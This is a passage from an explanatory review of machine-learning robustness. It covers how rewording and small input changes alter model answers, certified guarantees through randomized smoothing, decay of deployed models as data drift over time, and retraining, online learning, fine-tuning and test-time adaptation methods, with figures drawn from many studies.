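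Individual answers can still change when average accuracy stays steady. Human checkers found that the answers to only 73% of questions were always right or always wrong across all 12 wordings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. *SecJev* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models for computer security decisions. Rewording 1,400 questions lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but each model got between 15 and 38 questions wrong that it had previously got right. Newly correct answers to other questions offset most of these errors.

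Results for larger models are more reassuring. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical cases involving a conflict of values. Rewording the prompt changed fewer than 9% of decisions. Repeating the same prompt changed 3%, because of the run-to-run variation described earlier. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

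Specialised models can be far more sensitive to small changes. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports on a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays. It was right 78.7% of the time, but rewording the questions changed 74% of its predictions. Targeted fine-tuning reduced this to 13%. The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was uncertain about, which fits the idea of a small margin. Restricting the model to the 80% of questions it was most certain about more than halved both errors and changed answers.

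*Framing Matters* (2026) found that, across six families of models, describing a situation in value-laden terms changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than neutral rewording did. More vivid storytelling had no more effect than neutral rewording. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), where the models had rules to apply, adding narrative detail changed only 194 of 6,734 decisions, or 2.9%. Clear rules may make models less sensitive to framing, but the two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

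### What can be guaranteed

Adversarial training offers no proof. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it shows at most that a particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences. Their own method, randomized smoothing, does give a guarantee. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

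R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case among all models that give the top answer with probability p at the original input, which is a model with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that model, a change of length d lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.32 could lower it from 90% to about 74%, and a change would have to be at least 0.64 long to lower it to 50%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works inside. In practice, p must be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a very high chosen probability rather than with certainty.

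A radius of 0.64 is small. If the change is spread evenly over a scan with 10,000 values, each value can move by only 0.0064, which is less than two brightness levels. The chosen change in the earlier example had a length of 1.0, so it would fall outside this radius. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides the content of the image. In 2019, a smoothed ImageNet model with σ = 0.5 classified 57% of ordinary images correctly. For 37% of all the images, its answer was both correct and provably stable up to a radius of 1.0.

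Most of the everyday changes in this section are also too large for the guarantee to cover. Brightening the whole scan by 0.05 is a change of length 5, and a slight rotation, a new camera or a pen mark can exceed the radius too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that cover regions of other shapes, but each needs its own mathematics. Ordinary smoothing can't be applied directly to a reworded question, because brightness noise can't be added to words. The guarantee also covers only consistency, so if the smoothed model misses a tumour, it is guaranteed to keep missing it after any change within the radius.

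### When a small difference should matter

Some small differences should change the decision. An early tumour may cover only a few pixels, and the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a referral letter. A model that ignored every small change would miss both. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* similarly warns that training models to ignore differences between hospitals or scanners can remove a shortcut, suppress a real medical effect, or both.

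The usual view is that decisions should change only for relevant reasons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains this in terms of margins, the distances from an input to the decision boundaries. Adversarial examples exist when an input is farther from the true boundary than from the model's, so a change can cross the model's boundary while the right answer stays the same. In the opposite failure, a change crosses the true boundary but the model's answer stays the same. A good test therefore needs both irrelevant and relevant changes. The study of clinical values included both, and the models changed their decisions far more often when researchers reversed the ethical content of a case than when they reworded it.

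Training for stability alone does not make a classifier's decisions match people's. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each of which two of four adversarially trained classifiers confidently labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair matched a person's choice, the other did not, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

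Someone also has to decide which differences are relevant, and this can be hard even for experts. In the kidney study, D'Amour and colleagues treated the time of day as a sign of hospital routine, but they acknowledge that kidney function also varies over the day. A model that uses the time may be picking up hospital routine, changes in the patient's kidney function, or both.

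## How much do unchanged models decay as the world moves on?

A new camera or a pen mark changes individual images. Over months and years, the whole stream of cases can change while a locked model keeps applying the rule it learned at the start. The often-quoted estimate that 91% of machine learning models get worse with age comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), but the figure describes something narrower than all machine learning models.

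### Where the 91% comes from

The researchers used 32 sets of dated records from four industries: departure delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained four types of model on each set: ridge regression (a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights), a random forest, gradient boosting (a chain of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it) and a neural network. All 128 pairs of model and data set involved regression, which means predicting a number rather than a category.

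For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some days later. The measure was:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training time

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 1 means this error is the same as when the model was new, and 2 means it has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted relative error against the model's age and found that performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs.

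Some models decayed gradually, with relative error rising at most linearly over time. Others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. One neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the gap between the better and worse deployments widened, which an average would have hidden. Some errors followed the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger yearly swings in error and higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

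Some models of patient delays and of the weather kept almost the same error for several years, even though the patient data drifted downwards and the weather changed with the seasons. The average error of a fixed rule depends only on the rule and on P(x, y), so if the error keeps rising, something in P(x, y) has changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, with its true causes in the models. Their results do show that the change can be too subtle to see in a chart of the outcomes, and that it can make one model much worse while hardly affecting another. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest one in that data, whereas a weighted sum can.

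The 91% is a share of pairs that the researchers chose, not of systems in use. Of the 32 data sets, 26 come from airports and stocks, and the models are small by current standards. The researchers left out data with gaps or abrupt changes, and they don't say how much the error had to rise to count as degradation. The practical effect of a rise in error also depends on how well the model performed at first. They used only models that initially explained 70–90% of the variation in the outcome. If the squared error doubles and the outcome varies as much as before, a model that explained 90% now explains 80%, but one that explained 70% explains only 40%.

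### Training on the past, testing on the future

Ordinary test cases come from the same years as the training data. A time-split benchmark instead uses records from before a certain date for training and later ones for testing. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is an early collection of these benchmarks, with six tasks. The table gives its results for ordinary training as percentages of correct answers, except for death in hospital, where the scores are AUC.

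| Task | Same period as training | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female student, from a US yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field, from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the scores in the table fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values. The benchmark can't show how common such drops are, because they only accepted data sets with a substantial drop. They also tried other training methods, some designed for shifting data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

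Performance does not always fall steadily with time. Models trained on portraits taken before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some fashions came back.

### An old model or harder data?

A lower score on later data need not mean that the model is out of date, because the later cases may simply be harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with a new one:

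transfer ratio = old model's accuracy on later data / accuracy of a model trained on that later data

With one method, accuracy on the yearbook portraits fell from 99% to 77% around 1970, but the average ratio of the older model's accuracy to an up-to-date model's was still about 90%. This implies that up-to-date models would have scored only about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 would then come from harder pictures and 9 from the model's age. Portraits of men and women were more alike in the later decades.

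Yao and colleagues, by contrast, trained models on both periods of their benchmark as a check and attributed the drops to the shift rather than to difficulty. Both seem to contribute, at least for the portraits, judging by the figures from Iovine and colleagues. The distinction matters to anyone who pays for retraining, because new data can recover only the part of a drop that comes from the model's age.

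The ratio also gives a model's shelf life, the number of years the ratio stays above a chosen level. On satellite images, a model that the researchers updated each year and then left unchanged lasted 5.1 years on average. But they set the level at 60% of a current model's accuracy, which few hospitals or carmakers would accept.

### Do the most accurate models decay fastest?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of model on all data up to a given year, then tested them on every later period. On the yearbook portraits, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, started at about 93% accuracy and lost up to 13.9 points. The smallest plain network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti argue that the best models rely on details specific to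 their period, such as hairstyles, and that these details change first.

Their results can also be read as less worrying when compared with guessing, which gets half of the portraits right. By that measure, the convolutional network lost about a third of its advantage, and the plain network slightly more. The convolutional network also remained far more accurate on future portraits, at about 79% compared with 62% for the plain network. The differences disappeared only for the most distant years, where all the models approached the level of guessing. A buyer should therefore compare how accurate models remain over the planned period of use, because a small drop may just mean that a model was not very accurate to begin with.

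Whether the models that start out most accurate also decay fastest depends on the task. On customer reviews, models that read words in order predicted star ratings best at first and then decayed fastest. In sorting research papers by subject, however, the main types of model started within about a point of each other and lost a similar 2.7–3.4 points of AUC.

### Business records and the newest data

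Most business data come in tables, such as loan applications or delivery times. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 data sets that researchers use to compare methods for tables. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 of those had the dates needed to test for it. They then built eight industrial data sets, testing models on later data than they were trained on. Several newer designs lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks, while simple neural networks and boosted trees did best.

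Part of this loss comes from how developers use the data they have. They hold back some cases for validation, to choose between versions of a model, and when the data is ordered by time, they often hold back the most recent ones. The model then never learns from the data closest to its period of use. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) instead chose validation cases at random from the same past data. Some of the newest cases then went into training, and predictions of the future improved. Methods that look up similar past cases gained the most, which makes sense because they depend directly on recent examples. Random choice also made results less stable, so they designed a time-based split that left a shorter gap between the training data and the period of use, and it performed about as well.

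Newer comparisons still have trouble isolating the effect of time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), its developers' report on a pretrained model for tables, found that carefully tuned simple networks led on the time-split data sets in a benchmark called BeyondArena. But those data sets tend to be larger, and on sets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives. The networks' lead may therefore reflect the amount of data rather than better resistance to change.

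### A warning system for students

Benchmarks only simulate deployment, but Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025) followed a real system in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*. Siberian Federal University uses the system to find students likely to fail a course, so that staff can help them early. One of the system's models uses weekly data from the university's online courses, such as clicks and grades. The version for autumn semesters was trained on 2022 data.

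This version had a recall, or sensitivity, of 0.991 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. That means it missed about 1 in 100 of the students who went on to fail a course. Recall fell to 0.58 in autumn 2023, when the model missed 42 in 100, and was 0.689 in autumn 2024.

Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that this apparently severe decay came from overfitting, meaning that the model had learned peculiarities of its training data that do not hold for other students. If so, the 0.991 never measured how well the model would work on new students. The timing supports their conclusion, because recall fell most between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, when the distribution of each individual input hardly changed. By autumn 2024 half of the inputs had shifted noticeably, yet recall had partly recovered. The weekly records may also have inflated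 the first score. If cross-validation put some of a student's weeks in the training set and others in the test set, the model could have recognised the student instead of predicting the result.

Drift probably played some part too. Another model predicted almost perfectly which year a record came from, so the combinations of inputs had changed even where individual inputs had not. Lecturers also redesign their online courses, which changes what a click means. The university's other model, which uses more stable records such as age and past grades, declined only slightly, but its score before deployment was lower, at 0.741 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

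### Language models after their cut-off date

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cut-off. If a country elects a new president after that date, the model still tends to give the old president's name, which is a case of concept drift. Word use also changes. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was once a computer security phrase and later became common in machine learning. They also cite Lazaridou and others, who found that language models predict text written after their training period less well, and that the gap grows with time.

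How fast a model's answers go out of date depends on the questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly at its cut-off, and each year the right answers to a tenth of them change at random. If the model never guesses a new answer, its accuracy after two years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If only 1% of the answers change each year, its accuracy is still about 88%. A search tool can supply newer facts, but it doesn't update the model's parameters.

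Holzinger and Colletti recently measured this decay for language, using smaller models that turn text into numbers for another model to classify. Most lost about 3 points of AUC when sorting later research papers, but two, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost 6.5 and 7.3. These figures may be too low, because they kept the language models fixed and trained only the classifier on text up to each date. RoBERTa, which most of their classifiers used, dates from 2019, so a classifier with a 2005 cut-off still benefited from a language model trained on much later text. The tests also measure subject labels and star ratings, so they don't show how quickly a chatbot's facts become outdated.

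### When a shift does harm

A theorem from 2010 helps explain why decay varies so much. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published it in *A theory of learning from different domains*, which Holzinger and Colletti cite as early work on the problem. For yes-or-no decisions, it sets a limit on a model's error in new conditions:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The old error is the model's error rate under the original conditions. The divergence d measures how far the inputs have moved, using the family of rules that the training method can produce. Any two of these rules disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones, and ½d is the largest possible gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules. d depends only on the inputs, not on the right answers. The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint rule's error rates in the two periods, where the best joint rule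 is the single rule in the family that makes this sum as small as possible. If no rule in the family fits both periods, λ is large.

The bound holds because, whenever the model is wrong about a new case, either the best joint rule is wrong too or the two disagree. The model's error on new data is therefore at most the joint rule's error on new data plus the share of new cases on which they disagree. That share is at most ½d higher than in the old data. In the old data, the model and the joint rule can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their errors on that data. Adding these up gives the bound.

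Suppose the input is a single number, the right answer is "yes" above 50, and the training method can only produce rules of the form "yes above some cut-off". The model has learned a cut-off of 52. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it is wrong on the 2% that lie between 50 and 52. The table shows what happens after three changes.

| Change | ½d | λ | Limit on new error | Actual new error |
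|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs now lie between 60 and 100 | 60% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Inputs now lie between 45 and 55 | 90% | 0% | 92% | 20% |
| Same inputs, but "yes" now starts at 70 | 0% | 20% | 22% | 18% |

In the first case, the inputs have moved a long way, but to a region where the model is always right. In the second, they have moved to a region where the model makes its mistakes. In the third, the error is nine times as high because the right answers have changed, even though the inputs have not.

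A change that looks small in everyday units can also be large in the theorem's sense. Suppose healthy patients' readings lie between 45 and 49 and ill patients' between 51 and 55, so a cut-off of 50 separates them perfectly. If a new scanner adds 6 to every reading, healthy patients' readings move to between 51 and 55, and the model flags all of them as ill. If the readings had been spread over thousands of units, the same shift would hardly have mattered.

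The bound is a worst case, and the first two rows show that the actual error can be far below it. It also gives the same limit for all models in a family that have the same old error, although D'Amour and colleagues found that such models can fail very differently on new data. The bound can't replace checking the answers, because a company can estimate d from incoming cases alone but needs correct answers from the new period to estimate λ.

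## How do learning systems take in new data?

When developers have correct answers for data from the new period, they usually retrain the model on them. Some systems instead adjust their parameters after every example, some adapt without any correct answers, and some keep the same parameters and change only the input they give the model.

| Method | What the system stores | What changes | Labels it needs |
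|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Past labelled data | All parameters, at fixed times | For the training data |
| Retraining on an alarm | The same, plus recent errors or inputs | All parameters, after an alarm | For the training data, and for the alarm if it tracks errors |
| Sliding window | The latest w examples | All parameters, at each refit | For every example in the window |
| Ensemble | Several models | Which models vote, and how much each vote counts | For recent examples |
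| Online gradient descent | The current parameters | All parameters, after each example | For each example, soon after the prediction |
| Fine-tuning | An existing model and a small new data set | Some or all parameters | Correct answers, or just text for a language model |
| Test-time adaptation | The current parameters, often with a copy of the original | Usually a small part of the parameters | None |
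| Retrieval, memory, examples in the prompt | Documents, notes or solved examples | Only the input | None for documents, answers for solved examples |

### Schedules and alarms

A bank might retrain its fraud model on the first of every month. This schedule is easy to plan, but the bank pays for retraining even when the data hasn't changed, and it may have to wait weeks to retrain after a change. It could instead retrain when a drift detector signals a change in the data, which seems more efficient.

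Dasari (2026) tested this in *When to Retrain*, using artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the right answers changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. Of the two alarms, one went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN, a common detector that compares the average error in older and newer parts of the recent record. The table gives percent accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrains.

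| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error-threshold alarm | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Updating on a schedule worked clearly better than updating in response to alarms under sudden and gradual drift. Alarms worked better when the right answers kept switching back and forth, but that difference was not statistically significant.

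The alarms performed worse mainly because they used their retrains poorly. When new models took effect almost at once, the threshold alarm reacted to noise and used up its whole budget, an average of 11.7 retrains, before the change. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual drift because the error rate rose too slowly.

A longer delay helped the threshold alarm. When each new model took 520 steps to train and install, accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about as good as the schedule. The system could not start a retrain while another was in progress, so it still had retrains left when the change came. This suggests that the alarm could have worked well if its retrains had been spread out. Delay can also disrupt a schedule. With a retrain due every 500 steps and a delay of 520, the system skips every second retrain and completes only about 10 of the 20 in its budget.

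Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, designed a policy that limits spending in this way. It keeps a running debt Q:

Q(next step) = max(0, Q + cost of any update − allowed average cost)

The policy keeps a running total that rises with each update and falls with each step without one. It estimates the benefit of an update from how far the current error is above the lowest error so far and how much the error has just risen. It updates the model only if this benefit exceeds a threshold, which rises with the running total. A small rise in error can therefore trigger an update after a period with few updates, but not right after several of them.

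Piaseczny and colleagues tested the policy on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They allowed updates on 10% of steps on average. When new styles arrived in random bursts, the policy averaged 73.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for a fixed schedule. On images of digits that changed in slow waves, the averages were 65.0% and 63.5%, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. Timing seems to matter most when the data change quickly. The policy needs labelled cases at every step to measure the error, and many businesses don't have them.

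### What a retrain is worth

None of these results says how much a company should spend on retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula:

total cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a retrain costs $9,000, each error costs $10, and the model makes 1,000 predictions a month. Then α is 0.9, so a retrain pays for itself only if it prevents at least 900 errors before the next retrain.

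This gives a quick check on whether to retrain at all. Let L be the most that one extra month of newer training data can change the error rate. If a retrain brings a model up to date by a months and the new model then serves for b months, it saves at most a × b × L. With L at one percentage point and a ten-month horizon, the most a single retrain can save is 5 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.3, well below 0.9, so the company should keep the old model. Regol and colleagues prove a general limit for a horizon of T periods:

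best number of retrains ≤ T − √(α/L)

In the example this is 10 − √90, or about 0.5, which also rules out retraining.

When retraining might be worthwhile, one method forecasts the error of both the current model and future models. It uses a simple regression, fitted to earlier models, that predicts error from when a model was trained, when it is used, and how far the data have shifted in between. The method then simulates the total cost with and without retraining and chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile, a cautious estimate of its cost.

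On Australian electricity prices with α = 0.9, a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would never have retrained, at a total cost of 2.68. The forecasting method cost 2.69, and retraining on ADWIN alarms cost 3.27. With α = 0.1, the planner retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83% accuracy. The forecasting method retrained too rarely, only 2.5 times, and reached 75%, but its cost was still lower than its rivals'. Across a range of α values, it had the lowest cost on six of seven data sets, not all seven as stated in the abstract. CARA, an earlier cost-aware method, had the lowest cost on flight delays, and some of the other differences were tiny.

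The method also needs a record of how earlier models performed as they aged. In the main experiments, it had data from seven past periods before the first decision. A company with a new product would lack this record, so it would have to start with a simpler method.

### Checking the replacement

Retraining sometimes makes a model worse. For example, readings from a broken sensor can look like drift, and retraining would then fit the model to them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called RAR, which can retrain, alert a person, or go back to the old model.

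RAR retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived (70% of the training window by default), and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts staff and keeps the old model. A new model first handles 20% of cases (a canary test), then all of them. The old model stays ready, and the system switches back to it if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted.

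These checks take time. In the experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late, and a full cycle took at least 6,390 cases: 2,690 to collect labels and 3,700 for the two stages of the canary test. If the world changes again within that time, the new model may be out of date before it passes the checks.

In tests on 13 data streams, RAR sometimes did worse than simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. When the penalty for a retrain was no more than that for one wrong prediction, retraining constantly or at every alarm gave the best or joint-best result on all 13 streams. RAR beat both of these policies and never retraining on only four streams, and only when the penalty for a retrain fell within certain ranges. On one of the four, the range was 41 to 1,013 errors. Below it, RAR's checks added more to the total penalty than they saved,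 and above it, never retraining was better.

When retraining required few resources, switching off the canary test improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the test had rejected many models that would have helped. RAR also did worse than alarm-based retraining on a stream with subtly corrupted data, which is the problem rollback is meant to solve. On that stream, RAR often trained on fewer examples because it did not wait for all the labels.

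But the experiments counted every error equally. A hospital might accept a model that is slightly less accurate on average in return for protection against one very bad update. The experiments don't show how much protection the canary test gives per update, because Sadeghian and colleagues stopped the test they had planned to measure this.

### How many examples to keep

Developers who retrain a model must also choose how far back the training data should go. Using more examples reduces the effect of chance, but old examples reflect conditions that have since changed. A sliding window keeps only the latest w examples and drops the oldest as new ones arrive.

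A simple model shows the trade-off. The error from chance falls roughly as 1/√w. If the right rule moves by Δ with each new example, the oldest example in the window is out of date by about Δw. Ignoring constant factors:

error(w) = 1/√w + Δw

The best w is where a slightly longer window neither raises nor lowers the error, so the derivative is zero:

−½ w^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, which gives w = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3)

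For Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 292 examples, with an error of about 0.09. If the world changes ten times as fast (Δ = 0.001), the best window shrinks to about 63 examples, and even with that window the error roughly doubles to about 0.19.

Choosing the wrong window can substantially increase the error. If a company keeps 292 examples when the faster rate applies, the error is about 0.35 instead of 0.19. If it keeps 63 when the slower rate applies, the error is about 0.13 instead of 0.09. In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance and it can change, so some methods shorten the window when they detect drift.

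An ensemble avoids choosing a single window by keeping several models from different periods. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) describes three well-known designs. The Streaming Ensemble Algorithm (2001) trains a new model on each block of data and replaces the weakest old one. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (2003) gives more weight to models that do well on the latest block, so an old model can regain influence if an earlier pattern returns, as in seasonal demand. Adaptive Random Forests (2017) give each decision tree its own drift detector and replace only the trees that have started to fail.

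In one set of experiments, frequent retraining on a sliding window often gave the best accuracy but needed the most computing and labels. The researchers also tried grouping similar inputs and checking each group separately for drift. This cut retraining effort by up to 75% and kept accuracy competitive. But they created the drift artificially, group by group, which suits a method that looks for drift in groups.

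### Learning from every example

Online gradient descent goes further and takes one small training step after each new example, as soon as the right answer arrives:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, gₜ is the gradient, which shows how the error on example t changes with each parameter, and η is the step size. After this update, the system can discard the example.

Mathematicians judge such methods by regret, the total error of the system minus the total error of the best single fixed rule, chosen with hindsight:

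regret = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over u of Σ ℓₜ(u)

Here ℓₜ is the error on example t, and u is any fixed set of parameters. Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that this regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of examples, T. The proof assumes that the error is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, as a function of the parameters. Suppose also that no gradient is longer than G and that any two allowed sets of parameters are at most D apart. (If a step would leave the allowed region, the method moves the parameters back to its nearest point, which never takes them further from u.) After one step, the squared distance from u satisfies:

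‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ · (θₜ − u) + η²G²

For a convex error, gₜ · (θₜ − u) is at least as large as ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(u), the extra error on that example. If we add up all T steps, most of the distances cancel, which leaves:

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The step size η = D/(G√T) minimizes the right-hand side and gives a bound of DG√T on the total regret. The average regret per example is then at most DG/√T, so using a hundred times as many examples reduces this bound to a tenth.

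This guarantee holds for any order of examples, even one an opponent has chosen. But it compares the system only with a fixed rule. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for the first 5,000 cases and "no" for the next 5,000. Either fixed answer is wrong half the time, so a system that is also wrong half the time has zero regret.

Dynamic regret is a stricter measure, which compares the system with a rule that can change at every step. Let P be the total distance this moving rule travels. The same proof, with an extra term for its movement, gives:

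dynamic regret ≤ G√(T(D² + 2DP))

If the rule never moves, P is zero and the limit is the same as the earlier one. If the rule moves by a similar amount at every step, P grows in proportion to T, and so does the limit. The system's average error may then never approach that of the best moving rule. The step size that achieves this limit also grows with P, so a system needs larger steps when the world changes faster.

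Piaseczny and colleagues found a similar pattern without assuming convex errors, which neural networks don't have. The gradient is zero when no small change to the parameters would reduce the error. Their upper limit on its average size shrinks to zero only if the total drift grows more slowly than time.

Frequent updates can still work well. Dasari repeated the comparison of retraining policies, this time using models that also updated after every example. Accuracy on the artificial streams was about 77% under every policy, including no retraining. Without these updates, the best policy reached 66%. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter.

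That result may not carry over to other systems. Dasari used only a simple linear model, which always received the right answer immediately after each prediction. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a hospital may need a biopsy to confirm a diagnosis. A system that learns from each example also changes constantly, so the version in use always differs slightly from the one staff tested.

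### Fine-tuning

Large models are too expensive to train from scratch whenever new data arrive, so developers usually fine-tune them, which means continuing to train the existing parameters on a smaller set of new examples. A classifier needs labeled examples. A language model can also learn from plain text, because the next word serves as the correct answer.

Developers can adjust all the parameters or only a few. A popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps each large table of parameters W fixed and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables:

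new W = W + B × A

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million parameters. A correction formed by multiplying B, with 8 columns, by A, with 8 rows, needs only 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many. A company can store a separate correction for each customer or task and undo an update by removing its correction. While a correction is in use, the model's answers to old questions can still change, and the model may lose earlier skills.

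### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using incoming data that hasn't been labeled with the correct answers. A camera in fog, for example, produces thousands of new images long before anyone could label them. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested several of these methods on image classifiers in *RDumb*.

The simplest method uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales values by their average and spread. A network normally keeps the averages from training. This method recalculates them for each new batch of images, which can remove some of the effect of fog or darkness.

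A method called Tent also changes the scale and shift that the network applies after this step, so as to make its predictions more confident. It does so by lowering their entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If a model is choosing between two answers and raises its confidence in one from 60% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, whether or not the answer is right. Lowering entropy often helps at first, when most confident predictions are correct. But the model can also lower entropy by giving every image the same label with complete confidence, and nothing in the data corrects this error.

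To measure how adaptation affects accuracy over time, Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage, such as blur or noise, gradually replaced another. The streams were ten times as long as the usual test. They said a method had collapsed if it became less accurate than the original, unadapted model. The table shows average accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty.

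| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New averages for each batch | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA resembles Tent but skips uncertain predictions and keeps the parameters close to their original values. It avoided collapse here, but with another type of network it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, while the unadapted model scored 42.0%. RDumb, the researchers' own method, adapts in a similar way but restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. With ResNet-50, it did better than all the more elaborate methods.

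Short tests had not revealed the problem. A version of EATA without the pull towards the original parameters scored 43.8% on the usual test but only 1.1% on the medium long stream. A developer who ran only the usual test could have chosen this version without knowing that it eventually fails almost completely.

Later work found the same weakness in a popular safeguard. Many methods use two copies of the model, a student that learns quickly and a teacher that supplies its target answers. The teacher changes slowly, as a running average of itself and the student:

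new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original parameters still make up about 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps, but less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of what the student has learned, including mistakes, which the teacher passes back to the student. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging only delays the collapse. With one common training method, accuracy on the long streams from the earlier work fell to 1.6%, compared with 16.8% without adaptation. Keeping the teacher's parameters fixed raised accuracy to 27.2%.

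A slower average has the same problem. With β = 0.9999, one method did better than the fixed teacher when the researchers repeated a test sequence 20 times, but much worse after 100 repetitions. To choose β well, a developer would need to know how long the system will run.

RDumb and the fixed teacher both work by keeping the system close to the original model, which limits how far it can adapt. They also help only with covariate shift, such as blur or fog. If doctors redefine a disease, unlabelled scans carry no information about the new definition, and a method that makes the model more confident may reinforce its outdated answers.

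### New information without new parameters

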